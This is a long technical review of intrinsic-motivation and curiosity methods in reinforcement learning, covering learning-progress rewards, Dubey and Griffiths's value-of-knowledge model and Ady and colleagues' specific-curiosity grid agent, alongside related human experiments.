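The world model hasn't yet trained on the observation it is predicting, so this measure avoids the false progress of the before-and-after comparison. If the new error at a noisy TV is as high as the old one, the reward is about zero. Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the ratio of the old error to the new one. A fall in squared error from 0.2 to 0.1 earns log 2, or 0.69, and so does a fall from 0.002 to 0.001. An agent can therefore keep earning a steady reward for refining predictions that are already good.

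### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues describe this reward as "a monotone indicator" of information gain, and support the claim with a theorem. The theorem assumes that the probability of the data depends on the model's parameters θ only through their mean squared error:

log p(data | θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + constant, with c > 0

It then defines the reward as the average of log MSE(θ) over the agent's beliefs before seeing the data, minus log MSE for one particular setting θ_D. This setting must fit the data at least as well as the agent's later beliefs do on average. The best-fitting setting always meets this condition. The theorem then has two results:

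- the reward is at least 1/c times the information gain
- the reward is zero when the gain is zero, and, under a further condition on the likelihood, only then.

These results don't guarantee that the relation is monotone, meaning that the observation with the larger reward always has the larger gain. For example, if c = 1 and two observations have gains of 0.1 and 0.2, rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 satisfy both results but put the observations in the wrong order. The theorem does limit the gain to at most c times the reward, so a small enough reward guarantees a small gain. This limit weakens as data accumulate. In the standard case with n data points, c is n/2, so after 100 points a reward of 0.1 allows a gain of up to 5 nats.

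The theorem also describes a different quantity from the one the agent computes. The theorem averages over all possible parameter settings, while the agent averages the recorded errors of one earlier world model on different observations. Hou and colleagues use a companion theorem to argue that the average over settings is necessary, because with a single earlier setting the reward could be negative even when the gain is positive. The proof needs an earlier setting that fits the data better than θ_D, but they say that in practice θ_D is the best-fitting setting or close to it, which leaves little or no room for a better one. The case for the method therefore depends mainly on its experiments.

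### How well it works

Hou and colleagues first tested their method on images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. Their method's rewards for the two cases were similar from the start, and both reached zero after about 150 steps. The noise-subtracting method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps to reach zero and gave higher rewards for the random case before then. A method that rewards distance from recently visited situations never stopped giving higher rewards for the random case.

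In a 3-D maze with 2,176 possible states, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited more states than agents using the other methods when a wall showed random pixels (1,434 states) and when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, the distance-based method led with 1,276, although the paper's averages imply that Learning Progress Monitoring reached about 1,269.

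The drawback of its caution is clearer in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. The table shows the share of possible positions and speeds that each agent reached, averaged over five runs. In the noisy version, an extra control could replace the agent's observation with random numbers.

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
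| Error in inverse-model features | 91% | 13% |
| Metric-based novelty | 89% | 32% |
| Distance from recent situations | 82% | 54% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 77% | 67% |
| Random Network Distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Noise subtraction | 33% | 13% |

Four methods explored more than Learning Progress Monitoring when there was no noise. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because its own results varied by about 15 percentage points from run to run.

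In three Atari games, each tested with and without noise, the learning-progress method had the highest score in four of the six conditions. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and made almost no difference in Ms. Pac-Man. The metric-based method scored highest in Space Invaders without noise but lost its entire score when noise was present. The results support using learning progress where noise is a serious problem. Where an agent can eventually predict almost everything, it may explore more if it is rewarded for disagreement among its models' predictions, or even for plain prediction error.

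### Subtracting the final error

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the total improvement in the world model's predictions over everything the agent has visited. Measuring this after each step would be slow, but most of the terms cancel when the improvements are added up without discounting. If the error on some situation falls from 10 to 7, then to 4, and ends at 2, the improvements of 3, 3 and 2 add up to 10 − 2. Each visit therefore contributes

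error now − error at the end of training

For the two levers, the reward before any learning would be 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits at A and 1 − 1 = 0 at B. This reward measures how much is left to learn, so in principle the agent doesn't have to improve before it gets a signal. But the agent doesn't know the final error, so a second network, the critic, estimates it by learning to predict the world model's error just after each update. The estimate depends on how good the current world model is, so early in training it is too high for learnable things. The reward then resembles ordinary one-step progress, averaged over similar situations.

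Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the world model's error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps and the share of time the agent spent there near the end.

| Intrinsic reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half |
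|---|---|---|
| Current error minus the true final error | 1.74 | 95% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| Random Network Distillation on the agent's location | 2.22 | 53% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 43% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| Random Network Distillation on the pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |

One-step learning progress did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to its high variance, since one update can produce a large drop in error on any cell. Their version also measures the drop on the observation the model has just trained on, so the false progress described above probably contributed. Random movement did well here because nothing blocked the way to the learnable half, and they expect it to do much worse in a maze. Time spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain how much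 each agent learned, because the agent with visit counts spent more time there than the random one and learned far less. The study used a single small grid world and didn't test ensembles or Learning Progress Monitoring, so it doesn't show which way of measuring progress is best.

### Progress without retraining

All these methods retrain a world model as the agent explores. Elmoznino and colleagues ask whether the agent could instead use an in-context learner, a sequence model that works out the rules of a new environment from the history in its input, without changing its weights. They assume an ideal learner, whose predictions follow exactly from the rules of probability, and compare two kinds of progress. The first is how much better the learner predicts an observation after seeing it than before. The second, which they introduce, is how much all later predictions improve when the history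 includes the observation instead of hiding it.

The lever example shows how these relate to information gain. The table gives the average reward for the first pull of lever A when the agent starts out knowing nothing about the lever's bias.

| Measure | Reward |
|---|---|
| Before-and-after improvement | 0.42 bits |
| Information gain | 0.28 bits |
| Improvement in later predictions, 99 later pulls | 0.27 bits |
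| Improvement in later predictions, 9 later pulls | 0.22 bits |
| Improvement in later predictions, 1 later pull | 0.08 bits |

The before-and-after measure is too high because it tests the agent on a result it has already seen. The measure based on later predictions is too low because the agent would have learned some of the same information from later pulls anyway. This second measure approaches the true gain as the number of later pulls grows.

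Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the gain always lies between these two averages in experimental design problems, where the result of an action depends on the action and the fixed rules but not on the agent's current situation. When the result also depends on that situation, no reward built from finitely many of the learner's predictions equals information gain in every environment. Their proof uses pairs of environments that agree on all those predictions but differ in how much there is to learn. For example, suppose one agent is sure that a coin is fair, and another thinks it is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both predict heads with probability 50%, but only the second would learn anything from a toss (one bit). Their predictions for two heads in a row differ (25% and 50%), but for any finite list of predictions, some pair of beliefs agrees on the whole list and still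 differs in how much there is to learn.

A changing situation causes another error that more data doesn't remove. Suppose a TV picks one of two pictures at random, shows it for two steps, and then picks again. An agent that has a perfect model of this rule still predicts the second step better after seeing the first. The later-predictions reward gives it 1 bit for every new picture, although it has learned nothing about how the TV works. In an experimental design problem, one result has no direct effect on the next, so this error disappears. The before-and-after measure also becomes possible, because the learner can predict what would happen if it repeated the same action. When the situation changes, the agent can't return the learner to the earlier situation to get a new prediction.

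The result shows only that no such reward is exact in every changing environment, so these rewards may still be useful there. The experiments don't test whether they are, since all three are experimental design problems. In one, the agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and measurements were noisier in some squares of a checkerboard than in others. Both progress rewards did as well as training the agent directly on the accuracy of its final predictions, while surprise did worse than choosing at random. The other two were the code-breaking game Mastermind and Alchemy, a game about how potions change stones. Surprise worked well in the ordinary versions of both games but did worse than random choice when one colour or stone gave random results, while the progress rewards continued to work well.

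### Noise, delay and places never tried

Progress is hard to measure from a few results, even when it is well defined. At lever A, an agent that expects heads 90% of the time has a surprise of 0.15 bits for heads and 3.3 bits for tails. If it averaged these surprises the way Oudeyer and colleagues averaged errors, its measured progress would typically be off by about 0.2 bits in either direction. After 100 pulls, the true remaining progress is less than 0.001 bits. A short run of tails would therefore look like a loss of skill and could make the agent switch to lever B, where its progress is steady at zero. Averaging over four times as many pulls would halve this noise, but the agent would take four times as long to notice that it had stopped learning.

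Delay is a bigger problem when predictions improve suddenly. Suppose a third lever repeats a fixed sequence of 50 results that looks random. Until the agent's model detects the repetition, its loss stays near 1 bit and its progress near zero, as at lever B. An agent that follows progress would probably leave before detecting the pattern.

Progress also provides no guidance about places the agent has never tried, because the agent has no errors there to compare. The robots of Oudeyer and colleagues relied on random actions to reach such places, and assumed that progress in a new part of a region would match progress in the rest of it. Random actions rarely reach a place that is many correct steps away. Hou and colleagues saw this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. Their agent's intrinsic reward faded as it ran out of things to learn, then rose sharply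 after about 20 million steps, once the agent had already entered a new part of the game. An agent that calculates expected information gain can value a lever it has never pulled, but only if its starting beliefs about that lever are reasonable.

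## Which gaps are worth closing

An agent that seeks only information gain or learning progress has no reason to prefer a lever that opens a door to one that does nothing, if it can learn just as much from either. It always has more gaps than time to close them, so it also needs a way to tell which answers matter.

### The value of knowledge

In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, Dubey and Griffiths begin with what curiosity ought to achieve. They imagine an agent among many things that each call for some response. Some will come up again, and the agent will earn a reward whenever it responds correctly. Until then, it has time to study only some of them.

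Each thing k has a confidence cₖ, the probability that the agent would respond to it correctly, and a probability pₖ of coming up in the future. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, an earlier version of the work, call pₖ the need probability, a term they take from Anderson (1990). The value of everything the agent knows is

V = Σₖ pₖcₖ

which is its chance of responding correctly to the next thing it meets.

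Confidence grows with the number of encounters hₖ, but each encounter adds less than the one before:

cₖ = 1 − e^(−αₖhₖ)

Here αₖ is a learning rate, high for things that are easy to learn. Curiosity about k is the rate at which V rises as the agent studies k:

curiosity about k = pₖ × dcₖ/dhₖ = αₖpₖ(1 − cₖ)

The factor dcₖ/dhₖ is learning progress, measured in confidence. The rule therefore multiplies learning progress by the chance of needing the result.

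### Three birds

Suppose an agent is learning to name birds from labelled photographs. It has seen one hoopoe, four finches and ten wrens, and it has time for one more photograph. The learning rate is 0.25 for every species, so a photograph removes about 22% of the agent's remaining doubt about the species it shows. The table compares two places where the agent might have to name the next bird. In the reserve the three species are equally common, and in the garden they occur in the same proportions as in the photographs so far. The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the agent's chance of naming that bird correctly.

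| Bird | Seen | Confidence | Need in the reserve | Gain in the reserve | Need in the garden | Gain in the garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoopoe | 1 | 22% | 33% | 5.7 | 7% | 1.1 |
| Finch | 4 | 63% | 33% | 2.7 | 27% | 2.2 |
| Wren | 10 | 92% | 33% | 0.6 | 67% | 1.2 |

An agent going to the reserve should study the hoopoe, the bird it knows least. An agent staying in the garden should study the finch, because it already knows the wren and will seldom meet a hoopoe.

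The formula gives the same answer in general. If every need probability is equal, curiosity is proportional to 1 − c and is highest for the least-known thing. If need is proportional to past encounters, curiosity is proportional to

αh e^(−αh)

This rises until h = 1/α and then falls. At the peak, confidence is 1 − 1/e, or 63%, whatever the learning rate.

Dubey and Griffiths illustrate the difference with a San Francisco resident, who on most days has more reason to wonder about the local weather than about the weather in Kakamega, Kenya. A job offer in Kakamega would change that, although the person's knowledge of both places would be the same.

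### Older theories as special cases

On this account, novelty theories describe a world like the reserve, where anything may come up next, while the information-gap theory describes one like the garden, where the future resembles the past. Dubey and Griffiths say that their curve for the garden-like world, −(1 − c) log(1 − c), closely resembles −c log c, the entropy formula they attribute to Loewenstein. The two curves agree only in general shape. Both rise and then fall, but theirs peaks at a confidence of 63% and the entropy curve peaks at 37%.

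The model resembles learning-progress theory when some things are harder to learn than others. If an agent has encountered several equally needed things h times each, it is most curious about those with a learning rate of 1/h. It therefore starts with easy things and moves to harder ones as it learns the easy ones. Learning-progress theory predicts the same order, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer useful progress.

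### Changing what people will need

In their first experiment, Dubey and Griffiths used the 40 trivia questions from Kang and colleagues' study. The 253 people in the analysis rated their confidence and curiosity for each question. They then went through the questions again and could reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds. Finally, they took a quiz on ten of the questions and earned 8 cents for each correct answer. Before deciding which answers to reveal, one group learned that the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about, and the other learned that every question was equally likely.

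Both groups initially rated their curiosity highest at moderate confidence, but their later choices differed, as the model predicts. When the quiz favoured familiar questions, people were about 14 percentage points more likely to reveal an answer at 50% confidence than at zero. When all questions were equally likely to appear, they were 27 percentage points less likely to reveal an answer at full confidence than at zero.

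A theory based only on the size of the gap can't explain this, because the gaps were the same and only the instructions differed. But participants earned money for correct answers, and someone revising for an exam would make similar choices without being curious. Dubey and Griffiths accept this because they count all information-seeking as curiosity, whatever the motive.

Their second experiment varied difficulty. In three games, 209 participants had to discover which arrow keys opened two boxes, with one key per box in the easy game, three in the medium game and six in the hard game. They tried each game briefly, divided 30 practice guesses among the three as they liked, and then played one game for a 25-cent bonus. The table gives the average number of practice guesses used on each game.

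| Trial guesses per game | Game in the bonus round | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All equally likely | 6.7 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| 8 | All equally likely | 4.2 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| 4 | Hard game 80% likely | 4.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

People moved on to the hard game sooner when they had more trial guesses, which learning-progress theory also predicts. The last row is better evidence for need probability because the people in it had the same experience as those in the first row and differed only in what they expected to face.

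Spitzer, Janz and colleagues (2023), in *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information*, tested a related prediction without a quiz. They asked 41 people to rate how important it was to know the answer to each of 20 trivia questions. For important questions, curiosity was high at low and moderate confidence and fell as confidence rose further, while for unimportant ones it peaked at moderate confidence. Importance alone predicted curiosity better than confidence alone, both here and in a second experiment with questions about COVID-19. It is uncertain whether importance caused the curiosity, because being curious about a question may lead people to rate its answer as more important.

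### One stimulus or two

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) objects that Dubey and Griffiths treat a trivia question and its answer as a single stimulus. The question makes a person curious by opening an information gap, and the answer ends the curiosity by closing it, so the two have to be different observations.

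This affects what the model's h can mean. Someone who reads a question five times without seeing the answer has had five encounters but is no more likely to answer correctly. Confidence rises only with encounters that contain the answer, and one may be enough. The problem doesn't arise with the bird photographs because each is labelled. An agent that sees an unlabelled bird could use the rule to decide whether the name is worth learning, but not where to look it up, such as in a field guide.

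### What people want to know

The model predicts which information people should want if they will use it later. Kobayashi et al. (2019) studied what people want to know when they can't use the information. In each round, a computer drew one prize from each of two lotteries, and the player won the sum. The player could choose one prize to see immediately, but the choice had no effect on the winnings.

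One lottery's prizes varied more than the other's. In one version the variances were 3,200 and 800, so the variance of the total was 4,000. Seeing the prize from the more variable lottery reduced the variance of the total to 800, while seeing the other prize reduced it only to 3,200. Someone who wanted to know the total as accurately as possible should always have looked at the more variable lottery, even if its average prize was smaller.

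Only 43 of 257 people chose which lottery to look at based on uncertainty alone. Another 185 tended to look at the lottery with the higher average prize, and most of these also favoured the one with the wider spread of prizes. Kobayashi et al. explain this as savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to a prize once it is certain. Golman and Loewenstein's attention weights could have a similar effect, since seeing a good prize draws attention to something pleasant. When the lotteries involved losses, people on average preferred to look at the one with the smaller expected loss, though this tendency was weaker.

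People may also choose inefficiently when the information is useful. *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand* reports that a large majority failed to choose the lottery that would tell them most about the total, even in versions where failing to do so made a reward two or four times less likely. But in *People adaptively use information to improve their internal states and external outcomes*, people were keener to buy information about a gamble when they thought the information would be useful, when they were more uncertain, and when they expected it to make them feel good.

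*Quantifying Curiosity* (Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo) used a story about two gold mines to separate several possible triggers of curiosity. Participants watched miners dig in one mine at a time and find gold or rocks. In 30% of rounds, a bandit stole any gold and left rocks. After each result, participants rated how curious they were about whether the bandit had intervened.

If a mine yields gold 70% of the time when the bandit leaves it alone, finding rocks means a 59% chance that the bandit was there. The participant is then uncertain about the bandit and may also be uncertain about the mine's true yield, which would be easier to estimate after finding out about the bandit. For each round, a Bayesian model calculated both uncertainties, the expected information gain about each, and the surprise, which is how much the result differed from the expected one. The table shows how much of the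 variation in curiosity each measure explained on its own, in experiments with 101 and 99 adults.

| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain about the mine | 31% | 22% |
| Uncertainty about the bandit | 16% | 27% |
| Surprise, ignoring the bandit | 15% | 8% |
| Uncertainty about the mine | 3% | 2% |

Uncertainty about the bandit equals expected information gain about the bandit, because the answer would remove all of that uncertainty. The two measures of expected gain together explained almost as much as all four measures did. People can therefore be very unsure about a mine without being curious, if the answer would teach them little about it. A simpler explanation for part of this result is that people may have had no interest in a question that was already answered. Gold proves that the bandit stayed away, so both expected gains are zero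 after gold.

A larger follow-up, *A computational approach to disentangling the triggers of curiosity*, tested 848 adults in its first two studies. Their curiosity depended most on how much they would learn about the immediate question, and less on what the answer would teach them about their broader learning goals. A third study found that this sensitivity to the immediate question was weaker in children aged 5 to 9.

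None of this is a direct test of need probability, because the participants in the mine experiments had no decisions to make. Liquin and colleagues leave open whether a rule like Dubey and Griffiths's would predict the ratings better. But the lottery results suggest that a designer who wants an agent to learn useful things shouldn't simply copy human curiosity.

### What a designer must know in advance

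A designer could apply Dubey and Griffiths's rule by multiplying an agent's learning-progress reward by an estimate of need. Of the two levers, this would favour the one that opens the door. The basic model treats all correct responses as equally valuable, so if some are worth more than others, the designer can also multiply by their value. The model also treats each piece of knowledge as separate, although learning about one bird often helps in learning about another.

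The need probability is the hardest number to supply. A warehouse robot can take it from records of past orders, but an agent whose future tasks are unknown has no such records. If the agent treats all needs as equal, the rule no longer separates useful knowledge from useless. If it estimates need from past encounters, small errors can change its choice. In the garden, the hoopoe becomes the best bird to study once its need probability exceeds about 13%, if the finch's stays the same. One sighting in fifteen is too little evidence to tell 13% from 7%. A species the agent has never seen would have a need probability of zero, so the agent would never study it unless the designer gave unseen things a small probability.

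The agent should also count what it comes across separately from what it chooses to study. Otherwise, each hoopoe photograph it chose to look at would raise its estimate of how often it will meet hoopoes, giving it more reason to study them.

The agent also has to estimate its learning rate. The model's confidence curve approaches 100% for everything, so the rule handles a fair coin correctly only if the agent already knows that its learning rate for the coin is zero. It can learn this only by measuring its progress, and that measurement is noisy and delayed.

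Dubey and Griffiths use errors in these estimates to explain why people are curious about things they will never need. They call British detective shows "the donuts of curiosity" because good acting makes a fictional murder feel as if it had happened among the viewer's acquaintances, where knowing the culprit would be extremely valuable.

An agent might instead learn from experience how useful information tends to be. In *A reinforcement learning framework for information-seeking and information-avoidance* (Cogliati Dezza, Molinaro and Verguts, 2023), simulated agents could pay to see three of six cards before deciding whether to play a lottery. One of those three cards determined the payoff. The agents kept running estimates of how information affected their mood, uncertainty and later winnings, and looked more often when the weighted sum of these estimates was high. They learned to look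 when card values ranged from −1 to 5 and to avoid looking when the values ranged from −5 to 1.

This is a misleading measure of usefulness. With the first set of cards, the best blind strategy is always to play, and with the second it is never to play. In both cases, an agent that knew the deciding card would earn one-seventh of a point more per round than the best blind strategy, before deducting any charge for the information. The simulated agents valued information differently in the two cases partly because they credited it with everything they won or lost after looking. They also updated their estimates only when they looked, so an agent that had stopped looking would be slow to discover that information had become useful. To reward usefulness, a designer would have to credit information only with the difference it made, which requires the agent to estimate what it would have earned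 without looking.

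## The object of curiosity: wanting one particular answer

Learning progress, information gain and the other measures so far score a place, an action or an observation. Someone halfway through a detective story wants one particular answer, the identity of the murderer. The solution to a different murder would not satisfy them, nor would a chapter of surprises about something else. Psychologists call this specific curiosity. It is hard to turn into a score because the person wants something they have never observed.

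### A known unknown

Ady and colleagues, who objected to treating a question and its answer as one stimulus, use the philosopher Ilhan Inan's term "inostensible concept" for what the person has in mind. It is a concept of something the person can describe but doesn't know. In one of G. K. Chesterton's Father Brown stories, a neat room has a splash of dark fluid on its white wallpaper. A reader who wonders about the splash combines the familiar concepts of a fluid, a wall and a splash into a new one, "how the dark fluid ended up on the wall". The reader can think about this, and plan how to find out, without being able to imagine the answer.

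An activated question in Golman and Loewenstein's model comes with a list of possible answers and a probability for each, whereas an inostensible concept needs only a description that the answer must fit. The difference matters here because few readers would have listed the answer that a waiter gives on the next page, which is that two clergymen threw soup at the wall.

The referent, or object, of an inostensible concept is the thing it refers to, which here is the story behind the splash. Ady and colleagues acknowledge that computing has no settled definition of "object", "concept" or "knowledge". The object of someone's curiosity might be a past event, a name, a cause or an average over many trials, and it isn't obvious what data structure could represent them all. They suggest instead defining the agent's aim, which is to add the story of the splash to what it knows. More than one observation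 could achieve this, since the reader can turn the page or ask someone who has read the book.

The agent would still need a test for whether an observation counts as the answer. The waiter mentions neither a dark fluid nor a splash, so a program that only compared words would miss the answer. The program also needs background facts, such as that soup can be dark and that thrown soup leaves a mark.

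### What starts curiosity and what ends it

The description of the wall makes the reader curious, and the waiter's remark ends the curiosity. The observation that prompts curiosity is always different from the one that satisfies it, because if the description had explained the splash, the reader would never have had a known unknown. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, make the same point with a picture of a mug whose writing is out of view. Someone who wants to read the writing turns the mug or walks round it rather than staring at the same side.

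A creaking floorboard looks like an exception, because the same observation seems both to start the curiosity and to end it. Someone steps on a board, hears a creak, and steps on it again to find out whether the step caused the noise. But it takes several creaks to settle the question, and each one changes what the person knows. Suppose that after the first creak the person thinks it equally likely that the step caused the noise and that the house creaks by itself, in which case it would creak on one step in five. If the board creaks again on the next step, the probability that the step is the cause rises to 83%. It rises to 96% after a second repeat and 99% after a third.

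Researchers disagree about which known unknowns make people curious. Berlyne thought the cause was a conflict between incompatible responses, Inan thinks a person also needs a certain interest in the matter, and others add a sense that the gap can be closed. A person can think about a known unknown without caring about it, so a program needs both a way to represent known unknowns and a rule for when to pursue them.

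### Five properties

Ady and colleagues drew on research on people and animals to identify five properties they think a curious machine should have, and they built a simple agent with three of them.

| Property | Meaning | In their agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Directedness towards inostensible referents | A curious learner takes actions aimed at finding the missing answer | Yes, programmed |
| Cessation when satisfied | Curiosity about the answer ends once the learner has it | Yes, programmed |
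| Voluntary exposure | The learner seeks out situations that make it curious | Yes, learned |
| Transience | Curiosity ends when something distracts the learner | No |
| Coherent long-term learning | Curiosity favours questions connected to what the learner already knows | No |

The human evidence for these properties is uneven. The evidence cited for directedness is an experiment in which researchers put a trivia question beside a lift, with a note that the answer was in the stairwell, and more people took the stairs. But the note told people where to go, and outside experiments a curious person often has to plan how to find the answer.

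Few experiments have tested whether curiosity stops once people have their answer. In one, people who had seen only a blurred picture reported more curiosity than people who had also seen the clear version afterward. Another found that people who had been curious about one trivia question tended to be curious about the next, whether or not they had learned the first answer. Ady and colleagues treat curiosity about the second question as a new episode that begins more easily because the person was just curious.

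Voluntary exposure is the most doubtful of the five properties as a description of people. Puzzles and mystery novels sell well, but in four experiments by Ruan and others in 2018, most participants declined an experience that would make them curious and then give them the answer. Ady and colleagues suggest that people learn to like particular kinds of puzzle through repeated good experiences, and that the experiments were too unfamiliar for participants to have learned to like them.

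The evidence cited for transience is a study in which people who had failed to solve a puzzle could work to see the solution. Fewer chose to do so when the offer came 24 hours later than when it came immediately. Transience also keeps a learner from searching forever for answers it can't find, such as the location of the nearest teapot orbiting the Earth.

Coherent long-term learning is the least precise property, because it depends on how the agent organises everything else it knows. Ady and colleagues think it would lead different learners to specialise in different subjects, so that a society of them would know more than a society of generalists.

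### The case against intrinsic reward

*Specific Machine Curiosity* (Ady, 2023), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, concludes that intrinsic rewards are unsuitable for producing the five properties. One objection, which Ady and colleagues take from Shyam and colleagues, is that these rewards are reactive. Like the reward in VIME, they come only after the observation, so they draw the agent back to where it has already been instead of on to the next unknown place.

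Another objection is detachment, a problem identified in work on the exploration method Go-Explore. Most intrinsic rewards shrink with repeated visits. Suppose an agent explores the first half of a corridor, leaves for another one, and uses up the rewards near the first corridor's entrance as it passes back and forth. No reward then leads the agent back to the unexplored half, even though it was once a few steps away.

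The objection most particular to specific curiosity is that reinforcement learning estimates the value of a situation from earlier visits, which works when the situation recurs. A rat that gets chocolate from a lever whenever a light is on should press the lever the next time the light comes on. But satisfying curiosity changes what the agent knows, and the agent doesn't go back to knowing only what it knew before. The value of stepping on the floorboard depends on how many times the agent has already stepped on it. A designer could treat the agent's beliefs as part of its situation, but then the agent would almost never be in the same situation twice and would have little past experience to estimate values from.

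These objections don't apply equally to every intrinsic reward. Dyna-Q+, an early agent, got a bonus that grew with the time since it last visited a place, which rewarded it for going back to check whether anything had changed. Ady and colleagues also accept that repetition helps an agent learn about anything partly random, such as the levers, and that a shrinking reward encourages the right number of visits.

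Planning addresses the criticism of reactivity more directly. Shyam and colleagues' own agent, MAX, can plan a route to places it has predicted but never visited. Go-Explore addresses detachment by having the agent go directly to a chosen place and explore from there. Older work on options, which are short-term behaviours with a stopping condition, already partly addresses cessation and transience, because an option can end when the agent reaches its goal or takes too long.

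In most work on options, however, the goals resemble ones the agent has met before. The IMAGINE system generates goals by recombining language. An agent that understands "open the red box" and "lift the blue cup" could set itself the goal of lifting the red box. Ady and colleagues see this as a step towards combining concepts into known unknowns. But the goal is still to bring something about, and an agent could lift the red box without answering any question.

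### An agent with a target

Ady and colleagues built an agent with a target of curiosity, the situation that it expects to give it the missing answer. The agent models someone who visits a bookshop, finds an intriguing book, reads to the end and goes back for another. It moves around an 11 by 11 grid whose central square represents the bookshop. Each visit to that square makes the agent curious about a target chosen at random from nine squares near the top of the grid.

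The agent can stay where it is or move sideways, up or diagonally up, but not down. If it moves off the top, it reappears in the middle of the bottom row, which represents home. The agent receives no task reward.

The agent keeps two sets of values. The persistent values, V, record which squares it prefers in the long run. The temporary values, V_curious, guide it to the current target. An earlier program for the board game Go gave Ady and colleagues the idea, because it kept general principles of the game separate from the details of the current match. All values start at zero, and the algorithm then repeats these steps:

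1. If the agent is in the bookshop, a separate module chooses a target.
2. The algorithm sets a temporary reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the target. Using a map of the grid, it works out the total for each square, with a discount factor of 0.9. A square d steps from the target gets V_curious = −10(1 − 0.9ᵈ), so the values rise towards zero as the agent gets closer.
3. If there is a target, the agent moves to the neighbouring square with the highest temporary value. Otherwise it moves to the one with the highest persistent value, except that 20% of the time it picks an action at random.
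4. After moving from square x to square x′, the agent updates the persistent value of x.
5. If x′ is the target, the algorithm deletes the target and sets all temporary values back to zero.

The update in step 4 is

V(x) ← V(x) + α[R + γV(x′) − V(x) − V_curious(x)]

where R is the task reward, here always zero, γ is 0.9, and α is a step size of 0.01. Without the last term, this is a standard rule that moves the value of a square a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next square. V_curious is negative, so subtracting it raises the value of any square the agent leaves while curious.

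Every target is four steps from the bookshop, so V_curious at the bookshop is −3.44. The first time the agent leaves the bookshop, V there rises by 0.01 × 3.44, or about 0.034. The next three squares on the way gain 0.027, 0.019 and 0.010. The target gains nothing, because the algorithm clears the temporary values before the agent moves on. (The paper's pseudocode gives no penalty for the last step to the target, but these figures use the formula in its text, which agrees better with the values it reports.) Ady and colleagues say they chose this update more by intuition than from theory, hoping the agent would learn to value the bookshop but not the endings of books it had already read.

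### Results

In 30 trials of 5,000 steps each, the bookshop ended with the highest average value on the grid, and the values of the targets stayed close to zero. The agent also slowly learned a path from home to the bookshop. When it first returned to the bookshop, the value of the square it had come from rose by only about 0.0003, and each later visit extended the path by about one square.

The thesis reports that the agent reached an average of 362.9 targets per trial. The shortest round trip is 11 steps: four to the target, two to leave the top of the grid and five from home to the bookshop. A perfect agent would therefore reach 455 targets. This agent reached 80% of that number, even though it had to learn the route and made some random moves.

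Ady and colleagues then removed one part of the algorithm at a time.

| Version of the agent | Average number of targets reached |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 362.9 |
| Positive temporary values instead of negative | 368.3 |
| Standard update, without V_curious | 54.2 |
| No temporary reward | 22.3 |
| No directed movement | 1.2 |
| Target never removed | 1.0 |

With the standard update, the agent still went straight to each target but never learned to prefer the bookshop, so it could find it only by chance. Without the temporary reward, nothing guided the agent, so it wandered at random throughout.

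The agent without directed movement did much worse than random wandering. It followed its persistent values even when it had a target, and as long as the target remained, every square it left gained value. It therefore kept circling whatever loop it started on, and in nearly half the trials it never reached a target. If it stood still, the value of its square could rise to ten times the temporary value there. Ady and colleagues compare this to wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage.

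When the algorithm never removed the target, the agent reached it on the fourth step and stayed there for the other 4,996.

The altered update, which raises the value of every square the agent crosses while curious, showed a weakness on larger grids. On a grid 101 squares wide, Ady and colleagues removed the jump back to home, so that an agent leaving the top reappeared at the bottom of about the same column. In one trial, the agent visited the bookshop only twice in 5,000 steps because it kept returning to squares it had crossed on the way to an earlier target. The value of these squares was falling, but too slowly to prevent this. On a grid 101 squares tall, the agent learned more slowly when the bookshop was 50 rows above home than when it was five rows above.

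Positive and negative temporary values gave almost the same results, which Ady and colleagues take as evidence that a machine's curiosity need not be unpleasant. But the two versions should behave differently if there is more than one bookshop. The positive version gives a square d steps from the target a temporary value of 10 × 0.9ᵈ. Suppose one shop's answers are 4 steps away and another's are 20. The temporary value at the first shop has a size of 3.4 in the negative version and 6.6 in the positive one. At the second shop, the sizes are 8.8 and 1.2. Regardless of how much the answers are worth, an agent with negative values would at first gain more liking for the shop whose answers are farther away, and an agent with positive values would gain more for the shop whose answers are closer.

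### What the agent was given

The agent learned only which squares to prefer. Ady and colleagues programmed its directed movement and its loss of interest once it reached the target, and they also supplied the two things that would be hardest to learn.

The module that recognises a gap and names its target follows a fixed rule that the central square makes the agent curious, and it picks the target at random from a list. Ady and colleagues call this module "oracle-like" and say that recognising gaps and predicting what would fill them is beyond the scope of their work. The agent also has a perfect map, so it can calculate the shortest route to any target. A reader who wants to know about the splash has no such map, because they don't know which page contains the answer, or whether any page does.

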